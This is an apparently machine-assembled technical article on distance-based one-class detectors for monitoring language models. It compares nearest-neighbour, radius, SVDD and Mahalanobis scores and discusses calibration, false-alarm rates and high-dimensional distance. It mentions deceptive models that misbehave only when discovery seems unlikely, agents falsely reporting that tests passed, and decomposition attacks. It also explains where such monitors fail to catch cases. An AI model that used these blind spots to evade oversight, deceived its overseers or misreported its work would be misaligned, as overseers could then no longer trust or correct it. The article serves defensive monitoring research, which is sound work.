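# Distance-based one-class detection of rare behaviours in neural network activations and outputs

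## What the detectors look for and how they are judged

A one-class detector is a classifier built from examples of a single kind. It has no examples of the opposite kind to compare against, so it classifies a new case by its distance from the stored examples. The idea is much older than its use in AI safety. *One-Class Classification*, a survey by Khan and Madden (2013), gives the example of monitoring a machine for faults. Readings from normal running are easy to collect, but most possible faults have never happened, and nobody wants to break the machine to get examples of them.

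Developers of large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots and coding agents, are in a similar position. They have enormous numbers of ordinary replies but few or no examples of the replies they most fear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) offer two reasons why examples of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend) might stay scarce. Training may have removed most of it, or the model may be deceptive and misbehave only rarely or when discovery seems unlikely. Tyagi and Heimersheim want to prepare for the second case.

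An ordinary two-class classifier learns a boundary from examples of both classes, so it has little to learn from when one class has only three examples, or none. A larger collection may still lack the relevant examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue for modelling safe data alone because new attacks and new categories of harm keep appearing that no labelled collection contains.

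### What a detector stores

To measure distance, a detector must first turn each prompt or response into a point. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. Chen and colleagues take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. In some of their models, this vector has about 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token response produces about two million numbers at a single layer.

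Most detectors collapse the activations of all the tokens into one vector, by averaging them, taking the largest value in each position, or keeping only the last token's. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, uses the final-layer activation of each prompt's last token in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, which gives one row of 4,096 numbers per prompt. It trains a conventional classifier on these rows, using examples of both classes, but a distance-based detector could store the same rows. At two bytes a number, 100,000 prompts fit in less than a gigabyte.

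Collapsing loses information, though. One false sentence in a long reply may barely change the average. The choice of layer also matters. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one layer per model, and they note that nobody knows in advance which layer is best for a concept.

Detectors can instead use only the text a model wrote, without looking at its internals. A second network, a sentence encoder, converts finished text into a vector called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, do this for agents, which are models that act through tools such as mail clients and web browsers. They write out each step as text (the tool's name, its arguments and what it returned) and embed it. Output embeddings need no access to the model, but they can only reflect what appears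 in the text. Researchers use activations in the hope that a deceptive model's internal state differs even where its text looks innocent. Tyagi and Heimersheim state this as an assumption and acknowledge that other researchers dispute it.

### Two designs, and a trap in the vocabulary

A normal-only detector stores examples of ordinary behaviour as its reference set, measures distance from them, and flags whatever is far away. Machine monitoring uses this design. The detector needs no examples of misbehaviour, so it could in principle catch a kind that nobody foresaw, but it will also flag harmless behaviour that differs from the stored examples.

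A behaviour-only detector instead uses examples of the unwanted behaviour as its reference set and flags whatever lies near them. Khan and Madden give the example of a classifier for personal homepages. Homepages are easy to collect, but a representative sample of everything else on the web is very hard to assemble. A behaviour-only detector can find more cases like those in its reference set, but it will miss misbehaviour that resembles none of them.

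The homepage argument applies rather poorly to language models, because a developer has a large sample of ordinary behaviour. With five bad examples and thousands of ordinary ones, the developer can train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on activations that uses both classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim report encouraging results from ten or fewer bad examples on two fairly simple tasks. A behaviour-only detector is worth building only if it performs better than such a probe, or is at least simpler or uses fewer resources.

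The word "positive" can mean different things in one-class classification and in safety work. Khan and Madden use it for the class with plentiful examples, so when their machine monitor accepts a faulty reading as normal, that is a "false positive". In safety work, "positive" means the unwanted class, so the same error is a false negative, or miss. The two usages agree for a behaviour-only detector, which makes the difference easier to overlook for a normal-only one. In the safety sense, the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that a detector flags.

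A builder who has only ordinary data can set a threshold and count how often ordinary cases cross it, but can't tell how many unwanted cases stay below it. Khan and Madden conclude that testing requires some unwanted cases, even when the detector is trained without them.

### When distance can work at all

Distance is useful only if the representation encodes the behaviour, if examples of the behaviour lie far from ordinary cases (or, in the behaviour-only design, close to one another), and if irrelevant variation does not hide the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest published analysis of how these conditions fail, though it studies image classifiers.

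A network may not learn to represent a distinction that its training never rewarded. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The vectors for the dogs fell among those for the cats, and a standard distance score told the two apart barely better than chance. A better distance score would not have fixed this, because the vectors mostly lacked the relevant information. Language models train on a far broader task, so they presumably represent many more distinctions, but whether they represent that a reply is deliberately deceptive has to be tested separately.

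The activations of deceptive replies could lie among those of ordinary traffic. Users often ask for fiction, role play and flattering birthday speeches, and if a deliberate lie moves the activation in the same direction as a short story does, the lie falls in a region that thousands of stored replies already occupy. The behaviour-only design has a different problem, because examples of the same behaviour may not have similar activations. A human reader may count a deleted log, a weakened test and a leaked password all as sabotage, but nothing guarantees that their activations lie close together.

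Activations and outputs also vary in ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim use a benchmark in which a prompt pressures a model to give a false answer. In one example, the user's boss says that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1905, and the assistant must agree. A truthful and a false reply to that prompt share a topic, a language, a length and most of their words, while both differ from a Python script in nearly every respect. A distance that counts all these differences equally therefore mostly measures topic and format. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most relevant directions improved a distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average, but the right directions changed with the kind of foreign image, and choosing them required examples of the images to be detected. A normal-only detector has no such examples, and a behaviour-only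 detector has only a few, which may share something accidental. If all five come from Python sessions, for example, the detector may measure closeness to Python rather than to the unwanted behaviour.

### Rare is not the same as harmful

Several neighbouring fields work on this kind of problem, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers use these terms more or less interchangeably. All of them refer to detecting departures from some body of data, whether or not those departures are harmful. For safety purposes, it helps to distinguish a rare input, a rare internal state and a harmful act, because each can occur without the others.

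A user might ask for a soup recipe and accidentally paste a forty-character parcel number into the request. Nobody will have sent that exact text before, but the model may well process it much like any other soup request and return a recipe.

An ordinary input can also lead to an unusual internal state. Salehi and colleagues observe that an image may be close to others in pixel values but far from them in a learned representation. In language models, this can also happen by chance, because they usually choose each next token partly at random. For example, when asked for a cat's name, a model might happen to start with a word in Old Norse and continue from there. Its activations could then be far from anything in the reference set, even though the reply is harmless.

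A detector of rare behaviour can miss harmful behaviour that is common. For example, a coding agent might often report that tests passed when it never ran them. The requests are routine, the internal states resemble thousands of stored ones, and each false report does damage. A normal-only detector built from that agent's own traffic would have the false reports in its reference set as examples of normal behaviour. Salehi and colleagues distinguish methods that assume a clean reference set from methods that tolerate a few abnormal cases in it by assuming they are rare. Frequent false reports violate both assumptions. Harm can also be spread over several steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that are each innocuous. A detector with one vector per message might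 find nothing unusual in any of them.

An alarm from a normal-only detector means only that a case is unlike the reference set. A person or another system has to work out whether the difference matters.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted cases but also flags more ordinary ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted case scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

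The AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a practical threshold. For example, one detector might score 90% of unwanted cases above every ordinary case and the remaining 10% below them all. Another might score every unwanted case above 90% of ordinary cases but below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary cases, the first catches 90% of the unwanted cases and the second catches none.

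Papers therefore also commonly report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator chooses what share of ordinary cases may be flagged, sets the threshold to match, and reports the share of unwanted cases above it. Chen and colleagues report results at a false-positive rate of 5%, Tyagi and Heimersheim at 1%, and Pramod and colleagues at 10%, so their true-positive rates are not directly comparable. Pramod and colleagues also decline to use the popular F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful, because it changes with the proportion of harmful cases in the test set, and misuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real use. Across eleven published evaluations of agent detectors, Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

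### What rarity does to the alarms

Suppose a model gives one million responses, of which 100 are unwanted. A detector catches 70% of the unwanted ones at a false-positive rate of 5%, which would count as a decent result in many papers. It flags 70 unwanted responses, but also 5% of the 999,900 ordinary ones, or 49,995. About one in 715 of the 50,065 flagged responses is unwanted.

The general formula, which Abbasi and colleagues use in their evaluation, gives the precision, the share of alarms that are true:

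precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of unwanted cases in the traffic, TPR is the true-positive rate, and FPR is the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on the FPR.

| False-positive rate | Unwanted cases caught (of 100) | False alarms | True share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 49,995 | 1 in 715 |
| 1% | 70 | 9,999 | 1 in 144 |
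| 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 1 in 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a small team could read every alarm. But a stricter threshold normally lowers the catch rate too, so the last row may be more realistic than the one above it. Knowing that a detector catches 70% at a 5% false-positive rate is not enough to tell which of the two rows it would match.

Assuming one unwanted response in 10,000 is not especially pessimistic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. None reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. Precision can be low even when unwanted behaviour is much more common. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, a detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879 but a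 precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the share of benign sessions that were unusual moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. A test on 1,000 ordinary responses will most likely produce no false alarms whether the true rate is 0.01% or 0.03%. The rate per response can also be much higher than the rate per token. If a detector scores every token and flags a response when any token crosses the threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token triggers a false alarm on almost 5% of 500-token responses, assuming independent errors. The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, but the per-token rate alone is still a poor guide to a reviewer's workload.

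A 5% false-positive rate can still be good enough for a first filter. If a second, more resource-intensive check dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept all the true detections, a reviewer would face about 570 cases, 70 of them real. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's internal monitoring is layered in this way, starting with lightweight classifiers on activations that are tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Because the company is still assessing whether these classifiers detect unknown kinds of misalignment, it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they leave unflagged. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but a slow one when the behaviour is rare. In the example, the first filter misses 30 unwanted responses, and a random 5% sample of the unflagged traffic would contain 1.5 of them on average.

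## How nearest-neighbour and radius detectors compute a score

The scores in this section rise as a vector becomes less similar to the reference set, and a detector accepts a vector if its score is at or below the threshold. A normal-only detector raises the alarm when it rejects a vector, and a behaviour-only detector raises it when it accepts one, but both use the same formulas.

To see how the formulas differ, suppose the reference set is (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (6,0) in a plane. The first four points form a small square, and the fifth is a stray point far to its right. The new case is (3,0), between the square and the stray point.

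### Scores based on neighbours

To compute a kNN distance, the detector measures the distance from the new vector x to every stored vector, sorts the results and takes the k-th smallest:

r_k(x) = ‖x − x_(k)‖

Here x_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean (straight-line) distance. From (3,0), the sorted distances are 2, 2.24, 3, 3 and 3.16, so the score is 2 with k = 1 and 3 with k = 3. A larger k makes the score depend less on any single stored point. But if a kind of behaviour has fewer than k stored examples, a new case looks isolated even when it is very close to all of them. A behaviour-only detector with five examples can't use a k above five.

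The kNN distance alone doesn't settle where the threshold goes. Datta's nearest-neighbour positive class method (NN-PC, 1997) uses k = 1 and derives a threshold δ from the reference set. For each stored point, it finds the distance to the nearest other stored point, and δ is the largest of these distances:

δ = max over x of (min over y ≠ x of ‖x − y‖)

The method accepts a new case if its nearest stored point is no more than δ away. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (Glavin, 2009) reproduces the formula for δ but describes the threshold in words as the maximum distance between two training examples, which is usually much larger. In the example, the formula gives 5, the distance from (6,0) to (1,0), while the verbal description gives 6.08, the distance from (6,0) to (0,1). A new case at (11.5,0) is 5.5 from its nearest stored point,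 so the formula rejects it and the verbal version accepts it. Implementers should follow the formula, because the verbal version accepts any case whose distance from a stored point is no more than the full diameter of the training data.

With δ = 5, NN-PC accepts (3,0), which is 2 from its nearest neighbour. Removing the stray point lowers δ to 1, so NN-PC rejects the same case. One stored point sets the threshold for the whole space, as one odd reply among 100,000 would.

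Tax's nearest-neighbour description (NN-d, 2001) uses a local threshold instead. It divides the new case's distance to its nearest neighbour by that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour:

ρ(x) = ‖x − NN(x)‖ / ‖NN(x) − NN(NN(x))‖

NN(x) is the stored point nearest to x, excluding x itself. NN-d computes ρ, the distance from x to NN(x) divided by the distance from NN(x) to its own nearest neighbour, and accepts x if ρ is at most 1. For example, the nearest neighbour of (3,0) is (1,0), at distance 2, and the nearest neighbour of (1,0) is at distance 1. The ratio is 2, so NN-d rejects (3,0).

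NN-d limits the stray point's influence to nearby cases but doesn't remove it. If the new case is one step further right, at (4,0), its nearest neighbour is the stray point, at distance 2. The stray point's own nearest neighbour is 5 away, so the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4 and NN-d accepts the new case, although it is further from the square than the case NN-d rejected.

A cut-off of exactly 1 is also very strict. A new ordinary case passes only if it is at least as close to its nearest neighbour as that neighbour was to its own nearest neighbour before the new case was added. For points scattered uniformly at random along a line, two-thirds of new cases pass, so the false-positive rate is about 33%. Glavin describes a variant by Munroe and Madden, built to recognise vehicle models, in which the user chooses the cut-off and can average over several of the neighbour's neighbours. Monitoring requires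 an adjustable cut-off of this kind. With thousands of dimensions, the two distances in the ratio also tend to become similar, which makes the ratio less informative.

The local outlier factor (LOF) extends the same comparison to k neighbours. It has three steps:

reach_k(x, y) = max(r_k(y), ‖x − y‖)

density_k(x) = 1 / (mean of reach_k(x, y) over the k nearest neighbours y of x)

LOF_k(x) = (mean of density_k(y) over those neighbours) / density_k(x)

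The first line sets a minimum for the distances, so that tiny gaps inside a tight cluster don't produce extreme ratios. A LOF near 1 means that the surroundings of x are about as dense as those of its neighbours. With k = 2, each corner of the square has density 1. The new case (3,0) has reach distances of 2 and 2.24, which give it a density of 0.47 and a LOF of 2.12. The LOF of (4,0) is higher, at 2.43, because its second neighbour belongs to the dense square and raises the neighbours' average density. Using two neighbours therefore corrects the mistake NN-d made there, but it wouldn't if the stray point had two other points close to it.

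### Scores based on a centre

A detector can also summarise the reference set by one centre. The mean of the five points is (1.6, 0.4), and (3,0) is 1.46 from it. Two corners of the square, (0,0) and (0,1), are further from the mean, so any sphere around the mean that contains the whole square also accepts the new case.

Support vector data description (SVDD) chooses the centre as well as the radius. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, describe it as a hypersphere around the target set, made more flexible with kernel functions. The basic version finds the smallest sphere that holds the reference points, with some allowance for exceptions:

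minimise R² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The centre is a and the radius is R. Each slack variable ξ_i measures how far point i falls outside the sphere (in squared distance), and C sets how heavily points outside the sphere are penalised. With a high C, the sphere must contain every point. For the five points, this gives a centre of (3, 0.5) and a radius of 3.04. The new case is 0.5 from the centre, closer than any stored point, so by this measure it is the most typical case.

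Slack helps only a little here. With C = 0.4, the radius shrinks to 2.43 and the stray point falls outside, but the centre only moves to (2.4, 0.4). The new case is 0.72 from the centre, still well inside, while the ordinary corner (0,1) is now slightly outside. The centre stays close to the stray point because it is a weighted average of the reference points, with weights that sum to 1 and none above C. Any point outside the sphere gets the full weight C, so slack limits a stray point's influence without removing it. With thousands of reference points, C can be far smaller, and a few stray points then do little harm.

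A single sphere fits badly when the reference set has several clusters. Kernel functions address this by replacing plain distance with a measure of similarity, most often the Gaussian kernel K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²). The detector then accepts x if the weighted sum Σ α_i K(x, x_i) is high enough, where α_i is the weight of reference point x_i. Many of the weights are zero, so the detector only has to store the points with non-zero weights, called support vectors. A small width s draws the boundary tightly around individual points, and a large s makes it close to the plain sphere.

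Choosing s and C is hard without unwanted examples, so Tax and Duin proposed scattering artificial outliers in and around the sphere and measuring how many the sphere accepted. According to Glavin, this gave promising results in up to 30 dimensions but was not feasible with very many dimensions. An activation with 4,096 numbers has far more than 30 dimensions.

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), from Schölkopf and colleagues, uses a plane instead of a sphere. After applying a kernel, it finds the plane that separates nearly all the reference points from the origin by the widest margin. A parameter ν caps the share of reference points left on the wrong side. According to Glavin, the method's main drawback is that it uses the origin to represent all abnormal cases, which may not lie in that direction.

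With a Gaussian kernel, the one-class SVM and SVDD draw the same boundary when their settings correspond. The kernel gives every vector a length of 1 in the transformed space. For a vector z of length 1,

‖z − a‖² = 1 − 2 a·z + ‖a‖²

so requiring the distance from a to be small is the same as requiring the product a·z to be large, which is a plane. The same algebra holds without any kernel if a builder scales activations to unit length first.

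Deep SVDD goes a step further and learns the space. It trains a neural network φ to place all reference cases near a fixed centre c:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

A new case's score is the distance between the network's output for it and c. A network that ignores its input and always outputs c reduces the distance term to zero, but it is useless as a detector because every case then scores zero. The usual precautions are to fix c before training, away from the output that all-zero weights would produce, and to leave out the network's constant (bias) terms and any bounded activation functions. These precautions block the easiest routes to this collapse, but they don't protect any particular distinction between cases. The objective contains no unwanted cases, so training can shrink the direction in which they would have differed from the reference cases.

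Mahalanobis distance keeps the mean as its centre but rescales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary, singly and together. (The same letter marked a sum in the earlier formulas.) A boundary at constant D is an ellipsoid. If a builder fits a Gaussian, the multi-dimensional bell curve, to d-dimensional reference data, the log-likelihood of a new vector is

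log p(x) = −½ D(x)² − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

Only the first term depends on x, so ranking cases by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian. The quality of the ranking depends on how well the Gaussian fits the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard statistical test for normality on the internal vectors of an image classifier, and it rejected normality for every class.

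In the five-point example, (3,0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.88, while the stored points range from 1.04 to 1.96. The stray point increases the horizontal variance so much that a horizontal gap adds little to the distance. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. With 4,096 or fewer reference vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the matrix has no inverse, and the builder must either reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. A behaviour-only detector with five examples would depend almost entirely on that choice.

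### Six verdicts on one case

| Detector | Score of (3,0) | Compare with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN-PC | 2 | threshold 5 | accept |
| NN-d | 2 | threshold 1 | reject |
| LOF, k = 2 | 2.12 | about 1 for typical points | reject at any cut-off below 2.12 |
| Sphere around the mean | 1.46 | radius 4.42 to hold every point | accept |
| SVDD without slack | 0.5 | radius 3.04 | accept |
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 1.96 for the furthest stored point | accept |

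If (6,0) is deleted, all six reject. So the whole disagreement comes from how each method treats one unusual reference point.

Because of the stray, NN-PC allows ordinary points to be 5 apart anywhere. The three centre-based methods treat the reference set as one connected mass, so they count the empty middle as its interior, and would do so even without a stray. If half of a reference set were English conversation and half were Python code, the mean would fall between the two clusters, where there might be no ordinary cases, and a reply at the mean would get the best possible score. NN-d and LOF instead score each case by the spacing of the points around it.

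Which verdict is correct depends on what (6,0) represents. If it is a mislabelled case, accepting (3,0) is a mistake. If it is the only sample from a large but thinly covered region of legitimate requests, rejecting (3,0) produces a false alarm. Five points are too few to tell which is true, so choosing a detector partly means choosing an assumption about the data. Reference sets taken from real traffic will contain isolated points of both kinds. A mislabelled example has the opposite effect in a behaviour-only detector, where a single one among five could make NN-PC raise alarms on a large region of ordinary behaviour.

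### Deep kNN

Sun and colleagues revived the plain kNN distance for use inside neural networks. Their method, deep kNN, works as follows:

1. Run every training image through a trained classifier and keep the vector from the layer just before the output.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1, and store the results.
3. Do the same for the new image.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest.
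5. Flag the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts, typically, 95% of ordinary images.

After step 2, only direction matters. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the nearest neighbour is the stored vector with the smallest angle to the new one. Sun and colleagues found that the raw nearest-neighbour distance from a standard classifier performed poorly, and describe scaling as a key to making the method work. But scaling discards length, so in the five-point example (1,0), (3,0) and (6,0) all become (1,0), and the gap that caused the disagreement disappears. Scaling is a good choice if length is mostly noise, but a bad one if the unwanted behaviour shows up as unusually long or short vectors.

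The main small-scale test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The reference set had 50,000 images, each represented by 512 numbers, and k was 50. The foreign images came from five other collections, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. Sun and colleagues treat ordinary images as the positive class, so their "false-positive rate" is the share of foreign images that the detector misses. With 5% of ordinary images flagged, deep kNN caught 70.9% of foreign images on average, and Mahalanobis distance on the same network caught 62.1%.

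Deep kNN did better on average, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections. Mahalanobis distance caught 90.8% of the house numbers, against 72.0% for deep kNN, but only 16.5% of the places, against 52.2%. Deep kNN had the better average because none of its results were similarly low, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the unwanted cases will look like.

Both methods improved when the classifier was trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls images of the same class together. Deep kNN then caught 88.9% of the foreign images and a Mahalanobis method caught 83.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Sun and colleagues report that the share of missed images was 24.77 percentage points lower than with that Mahalanobis method. Someone monitoring an existing language model usually can't retrain it to make its activations more compact, so the results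 without contrastive training are the closer comparison. Most of the foreign images were also easier to detect because they came from visibly different collections. When they came from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs, deep kNN caught only 61.2% even with contrastive training.

A deep kNN score measures how far an input is from the reference data, which can be a poor guide to whether the classifier will make a mistake. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied deep kNN to radar image classifiers they had trained on simulated images with heavy added noise. They set the threshold to flag 1% of the reference data. The detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images of the same noisy kind, depending on the classifier and on k. It flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise.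 It also flagged between 45% and 94% of the simulated images without the added noise, although the classifiers still labelled these accurately. It flagged fewer of the real radar images, between 9% and 33%, even though the classifiers were less accurate on them.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold of a normal-only detector, the builder scores ordinary cases that are not in the reference set and picks a quantile of those scores. With 10,000 held-out cases and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is roughly the 100th-highest score. The cases must be held out because a stored vector is at distance zero from itself, which lowers its score. Detectors that fit a centre or train a network also tend to score their own reference cases lower than new ones.

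Conformal prediction, a family of methods for calibrating predictions on held-out data, makes this procedure exact. Given n calibration scores, the p-value of a new case is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the case if p is at most the target rate α. If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

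The guarantee holds because, if the new case is ordinary and comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the top j is therefore j/(n + 1), and ties can only lower the chance of a flag. Flagging when p ≤ α means flagging the top α(n + 1) ranks, rounded down, so the false-positive rate is at most α.

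The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), when the new score is higher than every calibration score. If the target is lower than that, the rule never flags anything. A builder could manually set the threshold above the highest calibration score, but the calibration data would not support a claim that the false-alarm rate was below 1/(n + 1). In the five-point example, suppose that each of the six points, including the new case at (3,0), is scored by its distance to the nearest of the other five. The new case scores 2, the stray scores 3 and each corner scores 1, so the p-value is 2/6. Even a case a million units away would get a p-value no lower than 1/6.

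A builder needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to reach a 0.01% false-positive rate, at which a small team could read every alarm. With only 9,999, the threshold is the single highest score, which makes it unreliable. The 0.01% rate is guaranteed only on average over possible calibration sets, and for any one set there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three times the target. With 999,999 cases, the threshold is the 100th-highest score, and the true rate will usually be within about 10% of the target.

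Unreviewed traffic causes another problem at this level. If one response in 10,000 is unwanted, a calibration set of 9,999 contains about one unwanted response on average. A better detector is more likely to give that response the highest score, which then becomes the threshold.

The counting argument also holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. A model update, a new group of customers or a new language can violate this condition. For instance, Rainey and colleagues calibrated the unflagged rate on noisy images, and it did not hold for clean ones. Twenty turns of one conversation resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than twenty separate conversations.

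Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every case a random score would satisfy it, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it would catch 1% of unwanted cases.

The builder of a behaviour-only detector can still control false alarms by calibrating on ordinary cases. The builder reverses the comparison and counts how many ordinary cases are at least as close to the bad examples as the new case is. Calibrating on the bad examples would control misses instead, but with five examples the builder can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/6.

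### Storage and query cost

The detectors differ greatly in what they must store. The table assumes 100,000 reference vectors of 4,096 numbers each and an exact search that compares the new case with every stored vector.

| Detector | What it stores | Approximate numbers stored | Approximate multiplications per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, NN-PC | every reference vector | 410 million | 410 million |
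| NN-d, LOF | the same, plus neighbour distances or densities | 410 million | 410 million |
| Kernel SVDD with 1,000 support vectors | the support vectors and their weights | 4 million | 4 million |
| Mahalanobis | the mean and the inverse covariance | 17 million | 17 million |
| Sphere | one centre and a radius | 4,097 | 4,096 |

Deep SVDD stores a single centre and an extra network, which it also has to run. A behaviour-only kNN detector with five examples stores about 20,000 numbers.

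Even the largest figure is small compared with the language model's own computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so an exact search over 100,000 vectors adds about 5% if the detector scores every token and almost nothing if it scores one vector per response. Reading the stored vectors from memory may take longer than the arithmetic, but a server can reduce the reading time per case by comparing many new cases at once.

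Larger reference sets take longer to search, so a detector may need shortcuts. Angiulli's *Prototype-based Domain Description for One-Class Classification* presents a nearest-neighbour detector that can keep only a selected subset of the reference points. Approximate search keeps all the points but examines only some of them for each query. Sun and colleagues used the search library Faiss and cite work on approximate search that takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. An approximate search sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour and returns a point slightly further away, which raises the score. The builder should therefore compute the calibration scores with the same approximate search that the detector will use.

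## What theory says about distance in many dimensions

The points in the last section's example had two coordinates, but an activation may have 4,096. We can work out exactly how this affects distances in a simple case, where every coordinate of every vector is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real activations don't look like this, but the simple case shows which of their properties matter.

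### Why distances become similar

Take two random vectors x and y. In each coordinate, their difference is Gaussian with variance 2, so the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms:

mean of ‖x − y‖² = 2d

standard deviation of ‖x − y‖² = √(8d)

relative spread = √(8d) / 2d = √(2/d)

The mean squared distance grows in proportion to d, but the random variations partly cancel, so the spread grows only in proportion to √d. The spread is 82% of the mean in three dimensions, 32% in 20 and about 2% in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, the distance itself is typically about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. If a detector stored 100,000 such vectors, the nearest to a typical new case would be about 87 away and the farthest about 94. This tendency of distances to become nearly equal is called distance concentration.

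Distances can also concentrate when the coordinates are non-Gaussian, correlated or have different variances. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved that for any fixed number of stored points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 whenever the variance of the distance, divided by its squared mean, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added. In their simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

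Beyer and colleagues also describe data that avoid this problem. When they generated points from two underlying numbers and spread them over as many as 100 coordinates, the distances behaved as they would in two dimensions. Tight clusters are another exception if the new case falls inside one of them, because its own cluster is close and all the others are far away and about equally distant. If the new case falls outside every cluster, the nearest cluster is no longer meaningful. That is a serious problem for a search engine, but a normal-only detector only has to check whether any cluster is close. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, also objected that arguments against nearest neighbours in high dimensions relied on overly restrictive assumptions.

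Changing the distance formula helps only a little. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied distances that raise each coordinate difference to a power k, add the results and take the k-th root. Euclidean distance has k = 2, and Manhattan distance, which just adds the absolute differences, has k = 1. Their measure of contrast is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. For two uniformly random points, with distances measured from the origin, the expected contrast is proportional to

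√(1/(2k + 1)) / √d

A smaller k therefore gives more contrast. Manhattan distance (k = 1) has about 29% more contrast than Euclidean distance (k = 2), and even a k close to zero gives only about 2.2 times the Euclidean contrast, whereas going from 20 dimensions to 4,096 divides the contrast by 14. Extra contrast also doesn't guarantee better detection, because it may come from coordinates unrelated to the behaviour.

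### Irrelevant dimensions do the damage

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, complain that researchers use "curse of dimensionality" for several different problems. They list distance concentration separately from irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant information. In the Gaussian example, we can work out which of these two problems makes a detector worse.

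Suppose the detector scores each case by its squared distance from the centre of the ordinary data. In d dimensions, the scores of ordinary cases have a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). In 4,096 dimensions, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is 90.5.

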